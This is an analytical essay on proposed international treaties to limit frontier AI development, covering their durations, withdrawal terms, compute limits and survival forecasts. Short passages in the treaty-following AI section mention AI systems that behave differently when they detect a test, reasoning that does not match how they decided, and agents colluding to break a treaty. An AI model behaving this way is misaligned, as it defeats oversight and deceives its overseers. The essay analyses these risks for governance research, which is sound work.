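No treaty yet limits how capable AI systems may become, but researchers have drafted several that would. The drafts' clauses on duration and withdrawal depend on how long the researchers think a restraint must last, and their estimates range from a year to many decades.

### How long a restraint would need to last

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two, one of the shortest periods proposed. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, proposes a 20-year moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

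Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, propose a halt with no fixed end date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that it should last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. Their main reason is that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as alignment. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably need years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power.

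The main objection to a long pause is that AI could do much of the alignment research itself, so a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) similarly argues for a ban because no technical way to keep control is in sight.

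These views require very different degrees of durability. An agreement has a 90% chance of lasting two years if its risk of ending is about 5% a year. For the same chance of lasting 20 years, the risk has to stay near 0.5% a year.

An open-ended halt has to outlast the research it makes time for. Suppose the research succeeds at a constant rate s per year and the agreement has a constant hazard h. If the two are independent, the chance that the research succeeds first is

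s / (s + h)

If the research takes 20 years on average (s = 0.05), a hazard of 2% a year gives a 71% chance that the halt lasts long enough. Reaching 90% requires a hazard of about 0.56% a year. If the research takes 40 years on average, a 2% hazard gives only a 56% chance.

A longer restraint also needs more members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt globally, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. So Amodei's restraint of a year or two might require only China's cooperation, while a 20-year moratorium would need nearly every country that could build large data centres to take part.

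### Four proposals

Scher and colleagues' report includes the full text of an agreement in fifteen articles. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much of the same text but gives power to more countries. Both drafts ban training a model with more than 10^24 calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). That is slightly less than developers used to train some models near the frontier in mid-2025.

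Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder "conditional" treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers could train models above a threshold if they submitted to audits by government AI safety institutes. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state responsible would have to ensure that work on the model paused. States wouldn't have to agree in advance how long a halt should last, because the institutes would assess each model separately.

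Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the most detailed later account of how a limit should end. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training.

| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Unlimited | Unlimited | None given | Fixed period, then until set conditions are met |
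| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months | None given | 4 months |
| Who can change the limits | US and China together | Majority of a 15-member council | AI safety institutes | A new organization sets conditions for raising them |

Scholefield and colleagues list the main provisions of a treaty rather than its full text, so negotiators could still add clauses on duration and withdrawal. If they didn't, the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply.

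### What a departing state would owe

Both MIRI drafts let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, the same wording as in many arms control treaties. The conditions for leaving are much less conventional. During the 12-month notice period, the state must help inspectors certify that it won't be able to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

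A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would therefore cover practically every commercial AI data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not readily find duties as extensive as these in earlier withdrawal clauses.

In effect, a state that left the treaty would still be barred from building advanced AI. This restriction has no end date, unlike the survival clauses in investment treaties. But a government that has decided to race would have little reason to give notice and spend a year dismantling its data centres. It could do better by cheating in secret, or by leaving at once and keeping its chips.

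The duties would be especially hard to enforce if the United States or China withdrew. In Scher and colleagues' draft, these two are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which must approve where a departing state's chips go. The council acts by consensus, and the withdrawal article does not remove a departing member's vote.

Scher and colleagues recognize that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options than those in their draft agreement. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or require new chips to have locks that need regular approval from several countries. These measures could work even against a major power, but each government would have to let a rival shut down part of its economy.

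### Twelve months' notice or four?

Finke proposes the shorter notice period to protect members from a country outside the agreement. In his scenario, an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so he recommends allowing members to leave within that time.

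With a 12-month notice period, the outsider could finish its data centre eight months before a member was free to respond. Scher and colleagues would instead try to stop the outsider, first by denying it chips and then, if necessary, by force.

A short notice period gives the remaining parties less time to react when the departing state is a leading developer. Finke's proposal limits the computing power used for training but doesn't confiscate data centres, so a departing state could prepare a larger run and start it on the first day after its notice expired. Whether a short or long notice period is better depends on whether the main danger comes from a country outside the agreement or from one of its leading members.

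Finke assumes that members can't shut down each other's chips and that the main penalty for breaking the agreement is damage to a country's reputation. Evidence from broken alliances and treaty exits suggests that this damage may be too small to deter a government that expects a large advantage.

### Action against states outside the agreement

Both MIRI drafts allow members to take "protective actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence or is about to. Members would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. They could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate for a proportionate action, and the Executive Council reviews it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that members don't themselves have to enforce the ban against non-members,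 but must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. They argue that the threat should be explicit because the agreement depends on deterrence.

This addresses a weakness of earlier agreements, which outsiders could undermine without breaking any promise. But a treaty can't waive the rights of a country that never joined it. The drafts rely on the UN Charter's right to self-defence, and many lawyers would dispute that training an AI model triggers that right.

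The threat is also most credible against countries that can't strike back. Few governments would bomb an American or Chinese data centre, so this part of the agreement would be least effective against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

### Keeping the limits up to date

A fixed limit on computing power weakens over time because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five years into an agreement, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit could produce a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The agreement would still be in force, and every party might be obeying it, but it would restrain AI development much less.

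The MIRI drafts therefore also ban research that would make AI training more efficient. If the ban works imperfectly, the computing needed to reach a given capability might still fall by a factor of 1.3 each year. After 20 years at that rate, developers could match the most capable model originally allowed with about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could do this training in about four days, and the drafts let anyone keep a cluster of that size without monitoring. The parties to a 20-year agreement would probably have to tighten its limits repeatedly, even if the research ban were fairly successful.

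Proposals differ on how often to review the limits. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, suggested reviewing their limits at least once a year, while other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues favour a review every couple of months. Both MIRI drafts let the head of the agreement's technical body change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

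In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China would both have to agree to change the limits. This prevents either from loosening them alone but lets either block a necessary reduction. In the book's version, a majority of the 15-member council can approve a change, and no country has a veto. That makes deadlock less likely but may make the treaty less attractive to the United States and China, the two countries it needs most.

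The two drafts differ in the same way on inspections of suspected secret sites. Scher and colleagues' agreement requires the council's unanimous approval, while the book's version requires only a majority vote. Under the unanimity rule, the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would still run its own intelligence operation and could take protective action without the council's approval, so a serious dispute between them could move quickly from suspicion to sabotage.

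Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China amend the agreement without the other members' consent. The book's version normally requires every party to accept an amendment, but if the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

### How a restraint could end successfully

An agreement might also end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke looked at the termination clauses of well-known arms control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

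Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. But the conditions appear in the report's discussion, not in the articles on duration and revision. The United States and China would have to agree later on whether they held.

Finke thinks good conditions should accurately reflect the danger, be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty and have successful precedents. These aims conflict. A date is easy to verify but is weak evidence that AI has become safe. A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments might reject its conclusion. AI companies would also have a financial interest in meeting the formal conditions whether or not the danger had passed.

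Finke therefore recommends starting with a fixed period and setting up a new organization to decide on the conditions by the end of it. This makes it easier to sign an agreement before everyone agrees on what safety requires. But developers who expect the limit to expire can prepare for a rapid expansion, and everyone who wants it to end knows when to lobby.

### Why escape clauses may suit AI badly

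A government that raises a tariff under a trade escape clause can lower it again later, but a model trained while an AI limit is suspended still exists when the limit returns. Its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned, are easy to copy, so other countries couldn't be sure that the government had deleted every copy.

Even the MIRI drafts would not undo past training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these models, so preventing their use would not be feasible. The draft only limits how much further training the existing models can receive.

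Once a dangerous model exists, the rest of the agreement would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. If the model could automate AI research, it might also find more efficient algorithms that make limits on chips less effective.

A penalty may not solve this. In the earlier trade example, a penalty of 20 worked because an escape in an ordinary year brought a one-time gain of only 5, while a government would accept a loss of up to 36 to preserve the agreement.

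If a model trained during one escape instead brought a gain of 5 every year, the total would be worth 50 at the same discount factor of 0.9. A penalty would have to exceed 50 to discourage the escape, but the government would abandon the agreement rather than pay more than 36. No penalty could do both jobs. (The gain would be smaller if the model soon became obsolete or a rival caught up.)

Defenders of escape clauses can reply that some AI restrictions are easier to suspend and restore than others. A ban on deploying a model is one example, provided nobody releases or steals the weights while the ban is suspended. According to Persuasion, American export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, in 2026. Disabling a model doesn't destroy it, so a company can restore access and later withdraw it again.

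Under the MIRI drafts, the technical body can pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities and let it resume once the body considers it safe. It can also approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, including some above the normal limit. An escape clause could build on these powers by permitting a specific supervised run during an emergency instead of suspending the whole limit.

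These examples make the reply fairly convincing for deployment and for narrow exceptions, but they give it little support for a general suspension of training limits. An unnecessary pause wastes time, but a suspension that lets someone finish a dangerous model may be impossible to reverse, so an AI agreement should probably make pausing much easier than resuming.

### What exists now

The arrangements that governments and companies have adopted are much weaker than the drafts. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and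 China calls them an "AI Dialogue".

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests wouldn't always align, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the talks nor the channel limits what either country may build, and the talks could lapse if the two governments simply stopped meeting. Scher and colleagues place secure communication channels in the second of six possible stages towards safe superintelligence, and their agreement would take effect in the fourth.

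President Trump signed the White House accord of September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2024, legally requires the states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party can leave on about three months' notice. The convention doesn't cap training or ban superintelligence. It also doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It could therefore last for decades without restraining the most dangerous AI projects.

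Anthropic's pledge to pause came closer to a real restraint. In its 2023 safety policy, the company promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, less than two and a half years later. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company didn't need anyone's consent to change the policy, and its restraint now depends partly on how close its rivals are.

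OpenAI later proposed, in a post on 30 November 2026, a limit on how far AI can surpass human abilities. The limit would apply to all the leading companies and loosen as safety methods and human capabilities improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A shared limit could remove some of the competitive pressure behind Anthropic's change of policy, but only if the companies could check that their rivals were complying.

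## Whether AI would shorten or lengthen an agreement's life

AI could strengthen several of the causes that ended earlier agreements, such as shifts in power and large gains from cheating. It could also make an agreement's technical limits less effective over time, even if every party obeys them. But governments might have unusually strong reasons to keep an AI agreement, and AI might eventually help them enforce it.

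### Faster shifts in power

Alliances were about two and a half times as likely to end in violation after a member's share of world power changed by more than 10%. AI could bring such changes sooner. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that major wars and power shifts come largely from social processes and technological progress, and that AI systems thinking much faster than people would speed up both.

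The timing of a shift in power matters a lot. Suppose an agreement has a 2% yearly risk of violation, which rises to 5% after a large shift. The agreement has a 40% chance of lasting 30 years without a violation if the shift comes in year 20, but a 24% chance if it comes in year 3.

AI could also unsettle politics inside member states. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* lists job losses and political instability among the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Changes in domestic institutions were another reason some alliances ended early.

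The best reply is that a limit on AI would slow the changes that threaten it, because while it held, no country could pull ahead by training more capable models. But this protection is incomplete. *The Closing Window*, by MIRI researcher Barnett (2026), analyses a regime that would let countries keep running existing models, so a country with more chips could still gain an advantage. The protection would also weaken once a country started cheating, since the cheater's growing power would give the others more reason to leave. An AI agreement might therefore be fairly stable if the parties enforce it well from the start, but collapse quickly if they don't.

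Countries that expect to fall behind might accept an agreement in return for a share of the benefits from AI. But *Treaty-Following AI* points out that they might doubt the leading country would keep sharing them once it was far more powerful than they were.

### A lasting gain and a shared fear

A government that secretly trained a prohibited model could benefit from it for years. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so copies would be easy to hide.

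Barnett examines 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. These include creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and continued progress in algorithms. Governments could recover more easily from others, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections.

On the other hand, governments may fear that breaking the agreement would lead to a catastrophe that would harm them too. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

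Let p be the chance that racing ahead ends in catastrophe, G the gain if it doesn't, and L the loss if it does. A government that would otherwise be safe gains from racing only if

(1 − p)G > pL

If p is 10%, a loss more than nine times as large as the gain is enough to deter a breach. Most leaders would probably consider the destruction of their own country at least that bad. Unlike sanctions, this penalty doesn't depend on anyone detecting the breach.

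But governments may disagree about p. If a government thinks p is only 1%, the loss has to be more than 99 times the gain. The calculation also assumes that a government avoids the danger by holding back. If it expects a rival to race anyway, it faces much of the risk either way and may prefer to get there first. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for his own participation, saying that others would build superintelligence even without him.

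Fear might also fade if the agreement worked. After ten years without a disaster, some governments could decide the experts had exaggerated, especially if they were giving up large economic benefits.

### How quickly computing limits wear out

A fixed limit on training gets looser as algorithms and training data improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years the limit is looser by a factor of

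g^t

With g = 3, the limit is 3^5 = 243 times looser after five years.

The threefold rate comes from a study by Ho and colleagues of models released between 2012 and 2023. More recent estimates vary widely:

- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year from the length of tasks that models can complete, but relies on only two families of models for part of the calculation.
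- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year, and describes its method as quite unreliable.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

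The table shows how much some of these rates would loosen the limit of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft. The draft requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Once the limit is effectively 100 times looser, a developer could match the most capable model originally allowed with a run that needs no approval.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | How much looser after 5 years | Years until an unapproved run could match the original limit |
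|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 2.0 |
| 60 times | about 780 million times | 1.1 |

The highest rate seems unlikely to last five years, but even at the lowest rate, the limit would lose much of its force within seven.

The estimates differ partly because the data are poor. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, so some trend lines rest on a handful of models. Developers may also tune models to score well on tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. MIRI's estimate is of catch-up progress, meaning how cheaply developers can match a level someone else has already reached.

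Some of that progress comes from distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI describes an early example in which a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. An agreement that let people keep using today's most powerful models would also let them train smaller models on those outputs, unless it banned distillation.

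A cap on computing power might slow this algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress depended on larger training runs, capping their size would probably slow further progress.

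I wouldn't expect progress to stop, though. The paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data can raise capabilities on its own.

### Why some drafts restrict research

Governments could keep lowering the limit to offset this progress. At the threefold rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 within five years. Governments would then have to monitor far more computers, including many in ordinary businesses and universities.

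*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 but about 1,000 two years later. A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of reaching a given capability about 900-fold in five years, from, say, $100 million to roughly $110,000.

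Some drafts therefore also restrict research that would make training more efficient. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. They would also have to restrict research on distributed training, which could let developers spread a prohibited run across many small clusters that inspectors don't monitor.

Limits on research could give the agreement more time, but they would be harder to verify than limits on large data centres. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and governments may refuse to open classified laboratories. If AI systems learned to do the research, watching human researchers would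 achieve much less.

### Few chipmakers and better inspections

The concentration of the chip industry is one of the best reasons to expect an AI agreement to last. A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for specialized memory and for the machines that print circuits. New manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature, according to Barnett, so a country couldn't easily replace these suppliers. Most AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres.

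Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already sold would be harder to find, especially if smugglers had moved them or armies had installed them in secret facilities. Governments that expected an agreement might stockpile chips before it took effect. Barnett thinks the loss of control might be practically irreversible once many chips had spread to unknown owners.

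Concentration also gives the supplier countries much power over the agreement. If one of them left and sold chips to any buyer, the others might struggle to maintain the limits.

Better monitoring could reduce arms control's old conflict between verification and secrecy. Ideally, a device could show that chips were running an approved model and not training a new one, without revealing what the model was used for. Inspectors could also compare a model's weights with an approved version or look for unexplained electricity use. If the parties didn't trust these methods, they could disconnect the chips and let rivals check that the chips had no power. A shutdown would be much easier to verify, but the owners would lose the income from running existing models.

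### Treaty-following AI

Governments might also use AI agents to keep their promises. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that normally obey a government's instructions but refuse to do anything that would violate a particular treaty. The proposal could work as follows:

1. The states write a treaty that AI agents can read, and decide which agents it covers. It could apply only to agents that governments use, or also to private ones.
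2. Developers train or configure the agents to check the treaty before they accept a goal or take an action.
3. When a possible conflict arises, the agent finds the relevant provision and considers plausible interpretations of it. If the text is unclear, the agent consults other sources, such as rulings from a tribunal that the treaty has set up.
4. The agent estimates the chance that the action would break the treaty. If that chance is above an agreed level, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.
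5. The states check that each other's agents still work this way, and the tribunal settles disputed interpretations.

Suppose an official asks an AI agent to divide a prohibited training run among 20 data centres so that each part falls below the treaty's limit. If the limit applies to the total, the agent should recognize that the run is still prohibited and refuse.

A government that wants to violate a treaty secretly today has to rely on people who might refuse, tell a journalist or worry about prosecution. AI agents that were loyal to the government but indifferent to the law would remove those obstacles. In experiments that *Treaty-Following AI* cites, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Treaty-following agents could restore some of the protection against secret violations, and might let states accept less intrusive inspections.

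The technical requirements are demanding, because agents would have to interpret treaties reliably in unfamiliar situations and resist attempts to trick them. In a 2025 international law competition, AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, but judges found their substantive legal analysis weak. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its decision. States could instead test whether its decisions were acceptable, but some AI systems behave differently when they detect a test.

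A group of agents might also break the treaty together, even if each agent's step looked lawful by itself. The article concludes that current agents are too unreliable to use directly in such a system.

A government could also undo the arrangement by running unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre, or by using a private company's agents and denying responsibility. It could alter an approved model's weights, or replace the model with a new generation that didn't follow the treaty. Regular checks against an approved version could catch some of these changes, but only in systems that inspectors knew about.

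One proposal for protecting later generations is to have the AI systems that governments use for AI research make their successors treaty-following too. Those research systems might need so much access and authority that they would become dangerous themselves.

Human engineers could also carry out a prohibited training run without using treaty-following agents. The proposal would therefore restrain AI development more effectively if developers needed such agents. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open how the treaties should handle withdrawal. If a state could lawfully leave and then reconfigure its agents, the agents might improve its compliance while it was a member without making it stay longer.

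### Could AI preserve an agreement for millions of years?

Finnveden and colleagues make the much bolder claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let an institution pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. One of their example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

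The first part of the argument is that computers could preserve the goal. A treaty's drafters can't write down what they would want in every future situation, but an AI system could learn their intentions in detail and answer questions about new cases. Digital error correction could protect the stored information. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001% of the time.

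AI systems could then replace the people who run the institution. Unlike human officials, they wouldn't age or need successors, who might hold different views. They might still change as they learned, so the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state and have other systems supervise them. For a difficult decision, it could start several copies of the original system, give them the facts in different orders and compare their answers.

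Finally, an institution with overwhelming military and economic power could stop anyone from overthrowing it. It could also keep copies around the world of everything it needed, so that no local disaster would destroy it.

An institution would have a 90% chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of ending stayed near one in ten million a year. The history of human institutions gives little reason to expect a risk that low. Finnveden and colleagues reply that past governments ended because of foreign invasion, leaders' deaths, rebellion and changing values, and that AI could remove or greatly reduce each of these causes.

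Their argument depends on several assumptions:

- Developers succeed in building AGI.
- Researchers learn to align it with the institution's goals.
- The institution can prevent or correct later changes in those goals.
- The countries with most of the world's economic and military power agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

They are fairly confident about preserving information and defending a dominant institution, but less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals. They mainly argue that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* goes further and lists AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely lasting effects.

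The most serious objection for AI restraint is that an agreement can't rely on systems it forbids. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, but the AGI in this argument could, by definition, do that research. Exempting the enforcement body would create the kind of system the agreement was meant to prevent, and other states couldn't be sure that nobody had copied it.

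Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. The parties to an agreement could perhaps use such systems to inspect data centres or interpret its rules, but there is much less reason to think the systems could preserve the agreement for millions of years.

Using AGI to enforce a long halt raises a similar problem, because the AGI would have to be aligned. Supporters of a long halt want one largely because alignment is unsolved. By the time governments could safely trust AGI to enforce the halt, researchers would have solved much of the problem that justified it. Governments might still want AI to enforce a narrower ban, such as one on using advanced models to build weapons.

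The assumption of overwhelming power also fits poorly with an agreement between rivals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that states could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and give them the military means to enforce it. This might prevent broken promises, but each state would first have to trust those systems with power over its own security. Governments that won't admit inspectors to their military sites seem unlikely to accept that.

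Extreme durability could also be harmful. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a very stable institution with badly chosen goals could be an existential risk, and suggest allowing changes through approved methods, such as democratic voting. A restraint agreement meant to be temporary would need a similar way to end.

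## Turning base rates into a forecast for AI restraint agreements

Forecasters can use the rates at which past agreements ended to roughly estimate the chance that an AI restraint agreement would last. The percentages given below for that chance illustrate what follows from an assumed rate; they are not predictions.

### From death rates to fifty years

If a share d of organizations dies in each decade, the share that survives five decades is

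S(50) = (1 − d)^5

About 5% of international organizations died in the 1980s, 18% in the 1990s and 29% in the 1940s. An AI agreement that faced one of these rates for fifty years would have the following chances:

| Death rate per decade | Illustrative chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 77% |
| 18% | 37% |
| 29% | 18% |

Real organizations faced a mixture of good and bad decades. Multiplying the actual survival rates for each decade gives an average organization a 29% chance of surviving from 1910 to 1959, and a 54% chance of surviving from 1960 to 2009. One very bad decade makes a large difference. An organization that faces a 5% risk of dying in each of four decades and a 29% risk in a fifth has a 58% chance of surviving all five. If a second decade also carries a 29% risk instead of 5%, that chance falls to 43%.

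These figures are probably too high for a new agreement, because the decade rates cover organizations of all ages and young ones have usually died more often.

Alliances give a much lower answer. Using the mean lifetime of 9.3 years that Leeds and Savun report as a constant hazard, the chance of lasting 20 years is

exp(−20/9.3) ≈ 12%

This is too pessimistic because the mean leaves out the many years that the 44 censored alliances survived. The earlier rate of about 6.7% a year includes those years and gives a 26% chance of lasting 20 years.

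### Which past cases to count

The choice of reference class affects the forecast even more than this correction does. The table assumes that the rates calculated earlier for alliances and arms limits stay constant over time.

| Reference class | Endings per year | Illustrative chance of lasting 20 years | Illustrative chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances, all endings | 6.7% | 26% | 4% |
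| Alliances, violations only | 2.7% | 58% | 26% |
| Limits on weapons in use, without Rush–Bagot | 5.8% | 31% | 5% |
| Limits on weapons in use, with Rush–Bagot | 2.5% | 61% | 29% |
| Broad bans, pessimistic limit | 0.9% | 84% | 64% |

Some forecasters would start from frequencies like these, while others would argue that AI differs too much from anything in the table. Arms control is the usual comparison. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) uses past arms control agreements as analogies for an AI treaty.

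The main argument for using past frequencies is that people who draft an agreement can nearly always find reasons why it will last, as diplomats did in the 1920s. A forecaster who starts from a base rate has to explain why the next agreement should do better or worse than most earlier ones.

The argument against using base rates is that a past frequency is useful only if its causes still apply. Those causes can change even within one reference class. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that geopolitical conflict played a large part in the deaths of international organizations during the twentieth century, but that competition from the growing number of other organizations seems a more likely cause after the Cold War.

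It can also be hard to tell which class an agreement belongs to. In 1882 European countries founded a conference to standardize their railways. The work looked technical, but armies moved troops by rail, and France and Germany competed for control of the conference. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, it was practically deadlocked after 1914, though it formally existed until 1938. Rivalry between states could also deadlock a body that set technical standards for AI data centres.

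Saying that AI is different doesn't settle whether an agreement would last for a longer or shorter time. Faster shifts in power would raise the hazard, while a shared fear of catastrophe could lower it. A forecaster can state the size of the adjustment by multiplying the hazard by some factor m. The chance of survival then becomes

S(t)^m

Suppose we start from the 64% chance of lasting 50 years for broad bans. If AI doubles the hazard, that chance falls to 41%, and if AI halves the hazard, it rises to 80%. Starting from the 5% for limits on weapons in use, the same adjustments give about 0.3% and 22%. Two people who agree about how AI affects the hazard could therefore still disagree about the forecast because they started from different reference classes.

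Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a limit on AI is more like a limit on weapons that states rely on or a ban on something few states planned to do. Limits on weapons in use seem the better starting point, because governments and companies already want more capable AI. But a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody has built yet, as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit did, so bans of that kind deserve some weight too.

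The adjustment may also have to change over time. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. If such progress puts more pressure on an agreement, these groups would expect the hazard to rise at quite different times.

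### Averaging over an unknown hazard

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can weight each one, but has to average their survival probabilities rather than their hazard rates.

Suppose an agreement's hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. Its chance of lasting 50 years is 60.5% at the lower hazard and 0.5% at the higher one, which averages to about 31%. Using the average hazard of 5.5% every year would instead give only a 6% chance.

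The two answers differ because nearly all the chance of surviving to year 50 comes from the possibility that the hazard is 1% a year, and using 5.5% throughout removes that possibility. At 10% a year, the agreement has almost certainly ended by then, and raising the hazard to 20% would hardly change the result.

The arithmetic is the same as for the earlier group of fragile and sturdy agreements, but here there is only one agreement and nobody knows which type it is. If it survives 20 years, the chance that it has the lower hazard rises from 50% to 87%. Its chance of lasting another 30 years is then 65%, compared with 39% for the first 30 years after signing.

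Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out what happens when the hazard could be anything between zero and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. The chance of survival is then

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

With K at 10% a year, the chance of survival is about 20% at 50 years and 10% at 100 years. A constant hazard of 5%, the average of the same range, would give 8% at 50 years and 0.7% at 100. The ratio between the two estimates grows with time because the survivors are increasingly likely to have had a low hazard all along.

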